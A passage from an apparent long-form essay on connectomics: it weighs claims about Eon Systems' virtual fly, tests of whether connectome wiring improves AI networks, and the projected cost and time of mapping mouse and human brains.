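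Using a training task to fill gaps in a wiring diagram requires researchers to know what the circuit is for. This is easy for motion detection, but nobody could write down a suitable task for most of the human cortex. If emulation needs such tasks, its proponents can't rely on the argument that a copy of a brain would work without anyone understanding it.

### Eon Systems' embodied fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) presented the fly as "a real uploaded animal". Michael Andregg is the company's chief executive, and Philip Shiu is its head of engineering.

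The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more cautious. Eon combined Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The program exchanges information between the body and the brain model every 15 milliseconds. Touching sugar activates taste neurons, for example, and virtual dust activates touch neurons on the antennae. The program then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and uses it to direct the body.

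| Part of the demonstration | Source |
|---|---|
| How activity spreads from taste and touch neurons | Shiu's model, based on the connectome |
| Which output neurons control feeding, cleaning, walking and turning | Eon's choice, based on earlier experiments |
| How strongly those neurons affect the body | Values that Eon set by hand |
| Coordinated leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
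| Activity in the visual system | Lappalainen's model, with little effect on behaviour |

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals down from the brain, and about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord that help turn those signals into movement. Eon used only a handful of the descending neurons and none of those in the nerve cord. Its brain model could send a command to go forward, but it didn't compute how the six legs should move.

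The LessWrong essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome and produce much the same video. The script would make the fly clean itself if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The essay concludes that this demonstration can't show how good the brain model is, but doesn't claim that the model is useless.

Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the figure. Alexander Bates, a Harvard neurobiologist, complains in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) that Eon's technical account didn't explain it either. The figure probably comes from Shiu's 2024 paper, which also reports 91 percent. If so, it measures the accuracy of predictions from a brain model that had no body, and many of those predictions were about neurons that did nothing. A co-founder's announcement, reposted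 in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives the same model's accuracy as 95 percent, the score from the screen of 106 cell types. Neither number measures how closely the virtual fly's behavior matches a real fly's.

In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) responded with a deliberately absurd model that attached the connectome of the worm, which has no legs, to a fly's body. Random connections carried signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons. A separate artificial network, rewarded for imitating real flies, learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The resulting model walked very realistically.

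Brunton and colleagues conclude that lifelike behaviour doesn't prove that a brain is lifelike, since the trained network did all the learning. They think a randomly wired network would have worked as well as the worm's, but they didn't run that test, which one of the paper's reviewers requested. Another reviewer suggested that the worm's wiring might have contributed, because crawling and walking are both rhythmic.

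The comparison with Eon isn't exact. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to connect the brain to the body, but Eon says it used ready-made walking controllers and connections set by hand. In either case, software outside the connectome produced the walking. Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the fly vision model, told the magazine that a random network connected to the same body might also produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying that "this is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a "digital twin" or "embodied model".

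Shiu's 2024 experiment with shuffled connections is still good evidence that the fly's wiring matters for feeding. Eon could repeat it with the body attached and see which behaviours still occur. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) recommends a stricter test, comparing activity inside the model with activity in real flies. For example, flies have a ring of neurons that works like a compass, and an emulation should have one that works the same way. This standard is realistic, since Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model has already reproduced the compass circuit.

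The male fly connectome includes the nerve cord, so future models could replace some of the ready-made controllers with real wiring. They will probably need to, because research from June 2026 challenges the idea that flies control their behaviour centrally (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*).

### How many neurons would researchers have to record?

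If wiring leaves several possibilities open, recordings of activity can help choose between them. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much recording this takes. They used pairs of artificial networks, with a "teacher" that stands for a real brain and a "student" that stands for a researcher's model of it. Both have the same wiring, but the student starts with different neuron and synapse properties and is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity.

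Work discussed in a van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) found that wiring is often not enough. A student network with the same wiring as its teacher can do the same task while its neurons behave differently. According to the seminar summary, recordings from a small subset of neurons can resolve this ambiguity, so that the student also predicts the activity of unrecorded neurons. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most useful to record.

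In the versions of the fly vision model where T4c correctly preferred upward motion, two of the cell types that send it signals, Mi4 and Mi9, also had the correct preferences for light and dark. In the versions where T4c preferred downward motion, those preferences were reversed. An experimenter who recorded only T4c could therefore have worked out the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9. Each neuron's activity depends on the neurons connected to it, so when the wiring is known, recording one cell gives information about many.

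This result is one of the most hopeful for emulation, because complete recordings of large brains are a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. In mice, calcium imaging can follow about a million cortical neurons, a little over 1 percent of the brain's neurons, and it blurs individual spikes together. If recordings from a small, well-chosen subset of neurons are enough, the lack of complete recordings may not prevent emulation.

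But Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's students had exactly the same wiring as their teachers and differed only in the values of certain properties. A model of a real brain may also lack some connections or whole kinds of signal, such as the neuropeptides in Usnea. Researchers might then learn from more recordings that the model is wrong, but not how to fix it.

Testing a circuit on harder tasks may help too. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four kinds of task. Networks trained on more complex tasks had more similar activity, but their connection strengths differed more. This helps an emulator only if the wiring is already known.

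Researchers can also learn more by interfering with neurons than by watching them. If two neurons fire together, one may drive the other, or a third may drive both. Activating one with light helps to distinguish these cases. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to guide such experiments, to measure how strongly each neuron affects the others. It suggests that small groups of fly neurons work largely independently, although short chains of synapses connect almost every pair of neurons in the brain. If so, researchers could study the groups one at a time.

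### Predicting activity without a map

Some of the most accurate models of neural activity use no wiring diagram. One is the "foundation model" of mouse visual cortex that Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published in 2025, which is the basis for the digital twin Ding's team used to study the MICrONS mouse. Wang's team trained an artificial network on recordings from several mice watching videos. With a little extra data from a new mouse, the network could predict how that mouse's neurons would respond, even to kinds of image absent from its training data, such as noise patterns. It could also predict some anatomical features of the neurons, including cell type.

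This shows that researchers can predict a great deal about what visual neurons do without knowing how they connect. But the network is a simulation in Zanichelli's sense, because nothing inside it has to correspond to the mouse's circuits. It can't show directly what would happen if a particular synapse were missing. It also depends on recordings that nobody could make throughout a human brain.

Biological structure seems to help models more when researchers disturb the circuit. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compares standard artificial networks with networks that obey certain biological constraints. The constrained networks better predicted what happens when researchers use light to change neurons' activity. These constraints were general features of cortical circuits rather than a full connectome, so the result supports sampling as well as emulation.

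The larval zebrafish may soon allow a more direct comparison. *ZAPBench* (2025) tests how well models can predict neurons' activity from their past activity. It uses recordings of more than 70,000 neurons, covering nearly the whole brain of one fish, made while the fish saw various visual patterns. Researchers also planned to map the wiring of the same fish's brain, which would let them check whether adding it to the models improves the predictions. A large improvement would show that the map contains information that recordings don't easily reveal. A small one would be harder to interpret, because good short-term forecasts may need only the neurons' recent activity, even if wiring is essential for predicting what the fish would do in a new situation.

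### Which missing details matter to which route

Information missing from a connectome can be a much bigger problem for emulation than for tissue sampling. Emulation requires nearly every property that affects behaviour, but researchers who sample tissue to find design principles can leave out many of these properties, especially if engineers will later train the new system from scratch.

| Missing from most connectomes | Problem for emulation | Problem for extracting rules |
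|---|---|---|
| Receptors and ion channels | Synapses may have the wrong strength or even the wrong sign, and neurons may fire too easily | Usually smaller, because training can set the strengths |
| Neuropeptides and other neuromodulators | The copy may respond the same way whether it is hungry, frightened or sleepy | Moderate, because some of these chemicals may guide learning |
| Gap junctions | Some neurons that affect each other directly appear unconnected | Moderate, though separate samples could reveal which types form them |
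| Glia | The copy lacks some slower influences on activity | Probably small, unless glia are important for learning |
| Plasticity, the ability of connections to change | The copy can't form lasting memories | Severe, because the brain's training method is missing |

Neuromodulators are a particular problem for emulation because their effects depend on the animal's state. A well-fed fly and a starving one can have almost the same wiring but react very differently to sugar. Eon acknowledges that its model largely leaves out hunger, arousal, hormones and learning. Adding a fixed average level of each chemical wouldn't solve this, since the levels have to rise and fall at the right times.

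Errors also accumulate in an emulation. If a neuron is slightly too excitable, it sends too many spikes to its neighbours, which may then send too many to theirs. Many of the ways brains correct such imbalances involve changing synapses or ion channels, so a model that keeps these fixed can't make those corrections. Researchers who only want to know whether one cell type connects preferentially to another don't have to run the circuit, so they avoid this problem.

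### Why a frozen emulation can't learn

Shiu's model and Eon's fly are both frozen emulations, in which connection strengths never change. Andregg acknowledges that the fly "cannot form long-term memories". Lappalainen's model did change during training, but the training estimated unknown properties and did not imitate how flies learn.

A frozen emulation could still remember things briefly. Neurons that excite one another can keep a pattern of activity going after the event that caused it. A network with fixed connection strengths can also pick up a new task from examples in its input, as large language models do. But the network loses what it picked up once the activity fades or the input is gone.

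A frozen human emulation would therefore be like a person with very severe amnesia. After surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new conscious memories, but he could still get better at tasks such as drawing while looking in a mirror. A frozen emulation couldn't improve with practice either, though it might still be useful for short jobs if people could restart it for each one.

To fix this, researchers need the brain's learning rules. A simple rule might be:

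change in strength = η × sender's activity × receiver's activity × reward signal

Here η sets the speed of learning. To test this rule, an experimenter has to measure the activity of both neurons and the reward signal, then see how the synapse changes. A connectome records the synapse only once, at death, so it can't show whether a medium-sized synapse grew from a small one, shrank from a large one, or stayed the same for months.

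Researchers can watch some synapses in living animals with light microscopes, or record from connected neurons while trying to strengthen the synapse between them. In the fly's mushroom body, such experiments have revealed part of a learning rule. When a fly smells something and dopamine arrives at about the same time, the synapses carrying that smell to certain output neurons become weaker. The connectome shows where the dopamine neurons meet this circuit, but researchers needed experiments on living flies to learn what dopamine does there. Programmers could add this rule to a fly model with fixed synapse strengths, but other synapses may follow different rules, and researchers would have to find out which rule applies where.

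Not knowing the brain's learning rules is a serious problem for both routes, but it is harder to work around in whole-brain emulation. Engineers who take only an architecture from the brain can train it with backpropagation, as Lappalainen's team did with the fly's visual system. Researchers could also use backpropagation to change an emulation's connections, but they would have to supply a training goal for each thing the copy was supposed to learn, and they would have little reason to expect it to learn as the original did or keep its existing memories.

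## Whether wiring rules taken from brains improve AI systems

Engineers can test a brain's architecture without its learning rules by wiring an artificial network like a piece of brain, training it by ordinary methods and comparing its performance with a conventional network's. Several groups have done this, mostly with the fruit fly's connectome. In the better-controlled experiments the fly's wiring sometimes helps, but so far only on small tasks that conventional software already handles well.

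### What MICrONS gave machine learning

IARPA paid for MICrONS to get better algorithms. Sandia National Laboratories helped evaluate the programme, and its newsletter, Sandia LabNews, reported that the teams hoped their maps of visual cortex would lead to "vastly superior computer algorithms for object recognition".

IARPA says the programme showed for the first time in mid-2019 that software drawing on neuroscience could beat the best existing methods, but it does not name the algorithm or the test. The most likely candidate is the method described in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (Li, Brendel and colleagues, 2019), developed mainly at Baylor with IARPA funding.

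The method addresses a weakness of image classifiers, which can fail on noisy pictures that people recognise easily. The team showed mice 5,100 grey photographs and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex. Because the recordings were noisy, they trained a model to predict the neurons' responses, then used its predictions to calculate how similarly the cortex responds to any two photographs. Finally, they trained an artificial network to sort small pictures into ten categories, with a penalty for disagreeing with the mouse about which photographs are alike:

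total loss = classification error + α × mismatch with the mouse

Here α sets how much the mismatch counts. At the highest noise level, this network classified about 50 percent of pictures correctly, compared with about 20 percent for the same network without the penalty. The penalty helped less when the mouse's similarities were shuffled or replaced with those from another artificial network.

The network also resisted deliberate attacks a little better, though far less well than the state of the art. By one measure, the smallest change that would fool it was typically 0.0034, up from 0.0025 without the penalty. A defence designed for that kind of attack had reached 0.029.

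Li and colleagues used the activity of the mouse's neurons but no data on their wiring, the connectome. Their method may not need mouse data at all. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, noticed that the similarity between the mouse's neural responses to two photographs closely tracked the photographs' pixel similarity, with a correlation of 0.83. They replaced the brain data with a rule based on a threshold, usually 0.8. At that threshold, two pictures count as alike if their pixel similarity is above 0.8, as opposites if it is below −0.8, and as unrelated otherwise. Networks trained with this rule were about as robust as the mouse-trained ones and failed against the same type of attack. The mouse data still contributed indirectly, because Attias and colleagues found their rule by asking why Li's method worked.

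These results are modest compared with IARPA's goals, which included learning from a single example. Li and colleagues mention only preliminary signs of better learning from few examples, and nothing from the programme appears to have become a standard tool in AI.

More than four years after the programme ended, researchers used the finished map to design AI models in two papers. *BioNIC* (2026) uses MICrONS connectivity to define an image classifier. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the same mouse's anatomy and recorded activity to shape recurrent networks, whose units feed signals back to one another.

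### Earlier designs borrowed from brains

Three older projects took ideas from the brain without a large connectome. The first, VOneNet, came out in 2020. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues, including David Cox of the Harvard MICrONS team, replaced the first layers of standard image classifiers with a fixed model of the primate primary visual cortex. The model's filters respond to edges of particular angles and sizes, and its units have random noise, as real neurons do. In one widely used network, this raised accuracy on images altered to fool it from about 16 to 51 percent. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from about 76 to 72 percent, and accuracy on images with common problems such as blur changed little. Part of the protection came from the noise. A follow-up, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), argues that the visual cortex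 model helps only if its responses match those of real neurons. VOneNet is good evidence that brain data can improve AI, but those data came from recordings of single neurons, not from a wiring map.

Also in 2020, Mathias Lechner, Ramin Hasani and colleagues built a controller that keeps a car in its lane with 19 neurons and 253 synapses, fed by conventional image-processing layers. They arranged the neurons in four groups, from sensory to motor, as in some worm circuits. The controller was far smaller than conventional ones and coped well with noisy images. But it also used an unusual, worm-inspired model of the neuron, so it's hard to say how much the wiring contributed.

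In the third project, a 2024 follow-up to Zador's argument about the genome, Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues trained a small network, standing in for the genome, to generate the connection strengths of a larger one. They compressed a number of standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the compressed networks could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any learning of their own. On harder problems, they also adapted better to new tasks. This supports Zador's general idea, but none of the wiring rules came from a brain.

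### Chess with a fly larva's brain

Once complete fly connectomes existed, researchers could use real wiring. In *Biological Processing Units*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the wiring of a fly larva's brain, which has about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections. The team, which included Jacob Vogelstein, who had launched MICrONS, kept every connection strength as it was in the larva and trained only the input and output layers.

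A network with the larva's wiring recognised 98 percent of handwritten digits, compared with 97 percent for a network with a frozen random layer instead. On pictures from ten categories, the scores were 58 percent and 52 percent.

Yu and colleagues also attached the larva's brain wiring to a trainable network that reads chess positions. After learning from 10,000 games, this system solved 59 percent of chess puzzles, far more than the transformers compared with it at the same amount of data, though its chess-reading network also received a list of legal moves, captures and defended pieces. A larger version solved 91.7 percent, beating a transformer with more than four times as many parameters, but only with the help of a program that searched six moves ahead. The team didn't test either system with scrambled larva wiring, so it is unclear how much the results depended on the real wiring.

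Part of the study comes close to what supporters of tissue sampling propose. The team divided the larva's neurons into sensory, output and internal groups, measured how densely the groups connect, and used those statistics to extend the original wiring into a network up to five times as large. Accuracy on the pictures rose with size and stayed above that of an ordinary network of the same size. This is encouraging, but the rules were very coarse because they used only three groups, and the team again had no scrambled version for comparison.

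### What a fair comparison needs

A network wired like a brain might outperform another network because it has more adjustable parameters or gets more training, rather than because of its detailed wiring. A fair test has to give both networks the same number of parameters and the same amount of training.

The control network also needs the right number of connections on each neuron. Real brains contain hubs with far more connections than most neurons have, and a simple random network doesn't. The number of connections can matter a great deal by itself, as *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* found in the fly larva. Researchers therefore start with the real connectome and swap connections in pairs:

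A → B and C → D become A → D and C → B

Each neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections, but after enough swaps its partners are random. If the real wiring still does better, the reason must be something other than its hubs.

Baselines also need their own tuning, because networks learn well only with suitable settings, such as how far each training step moves the connection strengths. If researchers choose settings that suit the connectome and reuse them for the baselines, the connectome has an unfair advantage. The test should include enough training data, because built-in structure is most useful when data are scarce. An advantage on a few thousand examples may shrink or disappear with a few billion.

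### How one advantage disappeared

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) shows how much these choices matter. Dhiman trained Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's visual system to report the direction of a moving edge. The control had the same number of neurons and connections, but its neurons were connected at random.

In the first comparison, both networks started with parameters already trained on the fly's wiring, which may have favored the fly's network. After five training steps, its error was 0.514, against 0.698 for the random network, and its neurons were about a third as active. Dhiman then gave both networks fresh starting values, and after that replaced the random network with one made by swapping connections. The table shows the control's result minus the fly's after five steps, so positive numbers mean the fly's wiring had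 lower error or less activity.

| Starting values | Control network | Difference in error | Difference in activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fly's wiring | Random | +0.184 | +1.206 |
| Fresh | Random | −0.002 | +0.032 |
| Fresh | Connections swapped | +0.0003 | −0.011 |

Giving the networks an equal start removed the advantage in error and most of the difference in activity. Swapping removed the rest of the difference in activity. Dhiman repeated the last comparison with five different swapped networks and three sets of starting values for each, and got similar results.

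This shows that the original advantage was an artefact, but not that the fly's wiring is useless. Dhiman trained the networks for only five or ten steps, and they had probably learned almost nothing. Their task was to output the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ) of one of six evenly spaced directions. If the software averaged the squared error over both coordinates, as such software usually does, a network that always answered (0, 0) would have an error of 0.5. The fly network averaged 0.516, and its swapped controls averaged 0.517.

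Dhiman also made only about one swap for every six connections. Each swap changes two connections, so roughly 70 percent of the "rewired" network was still the fly's own wiring. A longer experiment with thorough rewiring could produce a different result.

### Two advantages that survived

The fly's wiring did better in two other studies that included rewired controls. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a model based on the FlyWire connectome to control a simulated fly's body. They trained the model first by having it imitate an existing controller and then by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average error, in degrees, in the direction the fly faced.

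| Controller | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Sharpest turn compared |
|---|---|---|
| Fly connectome, with synapse counts and signs | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Fly connectome, all connections equal | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Connections swapped, all equal | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random network, all equal | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.76 | 13.90 |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the first row, but their control networks had no synapse counts or signs, so the second row is a fairer comparison. There, the connectome's lead over the swapped network is about half as large in the sharp turn and no smaller in straight walking. The fly's pattern of connections therefore seems to help by itself, and the strengths and signs help more when the task is hard.

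The practical gain is less clear. The controller that all these networks learned to imitate was an ordinary layered network, so conventional methods could already make the virtual fly walk. The connectome-based network was also slower to run and used more memory. The fly's nervous system evolved to control walking, so an advantage there may not carry over to other tasks.

Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, trained a network on tasks no fly has faced. They kept only the pattern of which neurons connect in the male fly connectome, which has 25.6 million connections, and replaced the real strength and sign of each connection with one trainable strength.

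The first task was adding whole numbers with a total of up to 100. On sums the networks hadn't seen, the fly's wiring averaged 92.8 percent and the rewired versions averaged 67.9 percent. The worst of four runs with the fly's wiring scored 78.8 percent, which was still higher than the best rewired run, at 72.5 percent.

In the second task, the network received signals through the neurons that sense touch, taste and movement in the fly's legs. For example, it might receive strong pressure on one leg followed by weak movement on another. It then had to match this scene, and the same scene in reverse order, to the right descriptions, using a vocabulary of 100 words. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. The fly's wiring scored 61.6 percent, averaged over four ways of connecting the inputs and outputs, and the rewired networks scored 44.2 percent.

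For one of those four arrangements, the team tested 20 rewired networks. The fly's wiring scored 71.4 percent and the best rewired network 58.9 percent. If the fly's wiring were no better than a random draw from the same kind of network, it would have had about a 5 percent chance of coming first out of 21. But the team had also used this arrangement to choose their training settings, which may therefore have favoured the fly's wiring. Its lead was 26 percentage points in this arrangement, compared with 12 to 16 in the other three.

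The comparison with ordinary AI is even weaker. A fully connected network with the same number of parameters scored only 8.7 percent, worse than guessing. Cho and colleagues trained it with the same settings as the connectome-based network, so it probably scored low just because it was badly tuned.

These tasks are very easy by the standards of current AI, but the results suggest a wiring rule worth testing. In the fly, 30 percent of connections are matched by another running the other way between the same two neurons. Rewiring reduced this to 0.5 percent and cut the average shortest path from the leg sensors to the output neurons from 2.6 steps to 1.4. Cho and colleagues suggest testing random networks that keep such features. If two-way connections alone gave the same benefit, engineers could add them to any network, and a tissue sample would have been enough to discover the rule.

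Some evidence also comes from robotics. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (November 2026) adds laser range-finding to a navigation network based on the fly's brain. This network was more robust than two conventional networks when vision failed completely, surfaces looked unfamiliar or the light flickered. One of the conventional networks, the compact MobileNet, did better when only the left eye failed. The fly-based network needed 2.9 to 4.6 times fewer multiplications per step than the conventional ones. Its designers still have to repeat the training from several starting points and test the network on a real robot.

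### Networks that train only the output

Other researchers use connectomes for reservoir computing, in which the connections inside a network stay fixed and only the final layer learns, as in Yu's larva network. This approach takes little compute. Two recent papers show how easily other factors can be mistaken for the effect of the wiring, even though the approach seems to isolate it.

In *The Whale That Outswam Evolution*, Guragain, Kakalis and Godino-Llorente (2026) tested whether networks built from the brain maps of six species would perform better with different connection strengths. One test, memory capacity, measures how well the final layer can reconstruct earlier inputs from the network's current activity. The worm's network scored 1.39 with its biological strengths and 23.91 after a search for better ones. Every species' network improved, which isn't surprising, since evolution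 didn't select brains for this test.

Guragain and colleagues argue that the biological connection strengths are still an essential starting point, because searches that began with random strengths did no better than the unaltered brains. But they tried random starts only on the memory test and with only one of their four search methods, the least effective one. They also didn't rewire the networks. Some of the maps are too coarse to support conclusions about neurons. The human map has 83 brain regions, with the connections between them estimated from MRI scans.

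In *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing*, Churchland, de Palma Aristides and colleagues (2026) tested the worm's wiring under 96 combinations of settings and found that its performance was relatively steady. Among the altered versions they compared it with, those that performed better tended to be more sensitive to the settings.

They also identified a problem with the standard way of making such comparisons. Researchers usually rescale every network so that feedback within it is equally strong, as measured by a number called the spectral radius:

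new strengths = old strengths × (target radius / original radius)

If the target radius is 0.95, a network with a radius of 19 has all its connection strengths divided by 20, while one with a radius of 9.5 has them divided by 10. Rewiring can change the radius, so a researcher who means to change only the wiring may also double the strength of every connection. Without rescaling, the feedback differs instead. Churchland and colleagues found that this rescaling was closely associated with the trade-off between performance and steadiness.

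Brain wiring may prove more useful for reliability than for performance. Cho and colleagues cite a 2026 study by McAllister and others in which small circuits from the fly did about as well as random ones on the tasks but were more robust to losing neurons.

### Why the gains might stay small

Brain wiring is a poor fit for today's AI chips, which are fastest when they multiply large, full blocks of numbers. Cho's network uses only about 0.09 percent of its possible connections (25.6 million of about 27.8 billion). Treating the connectome as a full block would therefore take about a thousand times more arithmetic than necessary, while skipping the missing connections requires collecting scattered numbers from memory, which is slow. Chips designed for sparse networks could reduce this problem, and the robot's savings suggest that there is something to gain. But for now, an architecture with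 slightly better accuracy may still be less practical than a conventional one that runs much faster.

Training may also produce the useful structure without a built-in wiring rule. When Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent network to classify images, similar units became more strongly connected, as in the mouse. Building in that rule from the start might speed up learning, but it is unlikely to give the network a new ability.

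Researchers may also be copying the brain at the wrong level. VOneNet copied how neurons respond and performed much better on one kind of problem. The connectome experiments copied which neurons connect, but usually replaced the neurons with much simpler units. Cho's units, for example, have no cell types or delays, and a circuit that depends on those may do nothing useful without them.

None of these experiments shows whether brain-derived wiring would help much larger models. The largest model tested has 25.6 million trainable parameters, while leading language models have many billions. A benefit could grow with size, as it did when Yu and colleagues enlarged the network based on the larva's brain. But the history Sutton describes in "The Bitter Lesson" suggests that built-in structure usually matters less as computing power increases.

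### What the experiments leave untested

Supporters of brain research such as Marblestone, who thinks AI research has neglected training signals, can reply that these experiments tested the wrong part of the brain's design. Nearly all the connectome networks described here learned by standard methods, towards goals that engineers chose. Their results therefore provide very little evidence about whether the brain's own learning rules or reward functions would improve AI.

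*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap whose co-authors include Marblestone and Payne, lists seven ways that neuroscience might make AI safer. One is to infer the brain's reward functions and other training goals, for example by working backwards from an animal's behaviour or comparing species. The roadmap describes many of the proposals it reviews as still "in embryonic form", often found only in blog posts, white papers and short talks.

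The reply is stronger for reward functions than for learning rules. Theorists have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could plausibly follow. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that several of them worked well on handwritten digits but fell far behind backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Those rules were educated guesses about the brain, so a rule measured in living tissue might still do better. The fairest test would probably be learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, which animals do well and networks trained by backpropagation often do badly.

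## What each route would cost and how long it would take

Most attempts to build AI from a connectome have used flies, partly because complete fly maps already exist. Emulating a mammal, or running similar experiments with its wiring, would require new maps. Estimates of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain range from about $10 million to more than $20 billion, and for a human brain from about $4 billion to $100 billion. The ranges are wide mainly because some estimates are based on existing methods and others on methods that nobody has yet made work at that scale.

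The best guide to the cost of tissue sampling is MICrONS, which Scientific American described in 2016 as a $100 million project. The money supported three teams, recordings from live animals and work on algorithms, so the map of one cubic millimetre must have cost less. But a finished map would have cost more than this one, because most of its axons still need proofreading. The main results came out nine years after the project began.

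### Wellcome's plan for a mouse

Most later estimates for mapping a mouse brain start from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by the British research charity Wellcome. It recommends aiming for a complete map, made with electron microscopes, within 10 to 15 years. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio breaks down the cost in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (2024).

| Step | Cost | Time |
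|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | 5 years |
| Aligning the images and tracing neurons with software | $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Schons gives a slightly wider range for imaging, $200 million to $300 million, and a total time of up to 17 years. Payne says proofreading accounts for more than 95 percent of the cost, though the figures in the table give a range of 86 to 95 percent.

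Wellcome estimated that proofreading might take 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. A total cost of $7 billion to $21 billion would work out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreaders, the same work would cost about $2 billion.

Proofreading a mouse brain with the conventional approach would almost certainly take longer than the "hundreds of person years" given in IFP's essay on the five-brain project. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, people spent an estimated 33 person-years proofreading the FlyWire brain, or about 28 minutes per neuron. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons, so proofreading its brain would take more than 16,000 person-years even if its neurons were as easy to correct as a fly's.

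Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that correcting just the local axon of one pyramidal cell in mouse cortex takes about 40 hours. Wellcome's total averages only about three hours per neuron, probably because more than half of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are small and simple.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm connectome, adjusted for inflation, to roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. These figures cover everything from preparing the tissue to proofreading. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Schons calculates that to map either brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

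### How many microscopes?

Imaging is a smaller part of the bill, but it sets a limit that better software can't remove. The speed of LICONN, an expansion microscopy method published in 2025, gives a sense of the scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours with a standard light microscope. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so one microscope running without a break could image

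0.001 × 8,760 / 6.5 ≈ 1.35 cubic millimetres a year.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a mouse brain at about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain at about 1.2 million. At 1.35 cubic millimetres per microscope per year, imaging would take about 370 microscope-years for the mouse brain and 890,000 for the human brain.

Faster optics would help greatly. ExA-SPIM, a microscope developed at the Allen Institute, collects image points 56 times as fast as the one used for LICONN, but at too low a resolution to trace every neuron. The second row of the table assumes that engineers can combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution. The third row uses Zanichelli and colleagues' figure for the best electron microscopes, which have 91 beams and record about 200 million points a second after allowing for interruptions.

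| Microscope-years needed | Ten samples of 1 mm³ | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICONN as published | 7.4 | 370 | 890,000 |
| LICONN with optics 56 times as fast | 0.13 (about seven weeks) | 6.6 | 16,000 |
| Electron microscope with 91 beams | 1.6 | 79 | 190,000 |

A laboratory with a few microscopes could image ten samples in a year or two with existing equipment. Imaging a whole mouse brain would require a large dedicated facility or much faster optics. Zanichelli and colleagues project that twenty electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about four years, but nobody has yet scanned a whole one at that resolution. For a human brain, they cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes running for a decade.

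The $4 billion figure for a human brain comes from the second row. It would buy 16,000 fast microscopes at an assumed $250,000 each, which could finish the scan in a year. The figure leaves out staff, chemicals, computing, storage and proofreading, and assumes optics that nobody has built. Schons's estimate of about $100 billion for a first human map is more complete. It uses current prices for equipment and storage, assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading, and multiplies the cost of a first mouse map, in the low hundreds of millions, by 1,000. Even this may be too low, because a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's.

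Imaging costs also depend on who owns the microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an advanced electron microscope can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to use. At that rate, imaging a mouse brain would cost between $700 million and $3.5 billion, far more than Wellcome expected. A project could achieve Wellcome's figure only by running its own machines almost constantly.

### Getting people out of proofreading

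Software has to be extremely accurate to trace a long axon. If each image covers 20 nanometres of depth, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. Software with a one in 50,000 chance of losing track of the axon at each image would lose 63 percent of such axons at least once. Many axons in a mouse brain are much longer than a millimetre.

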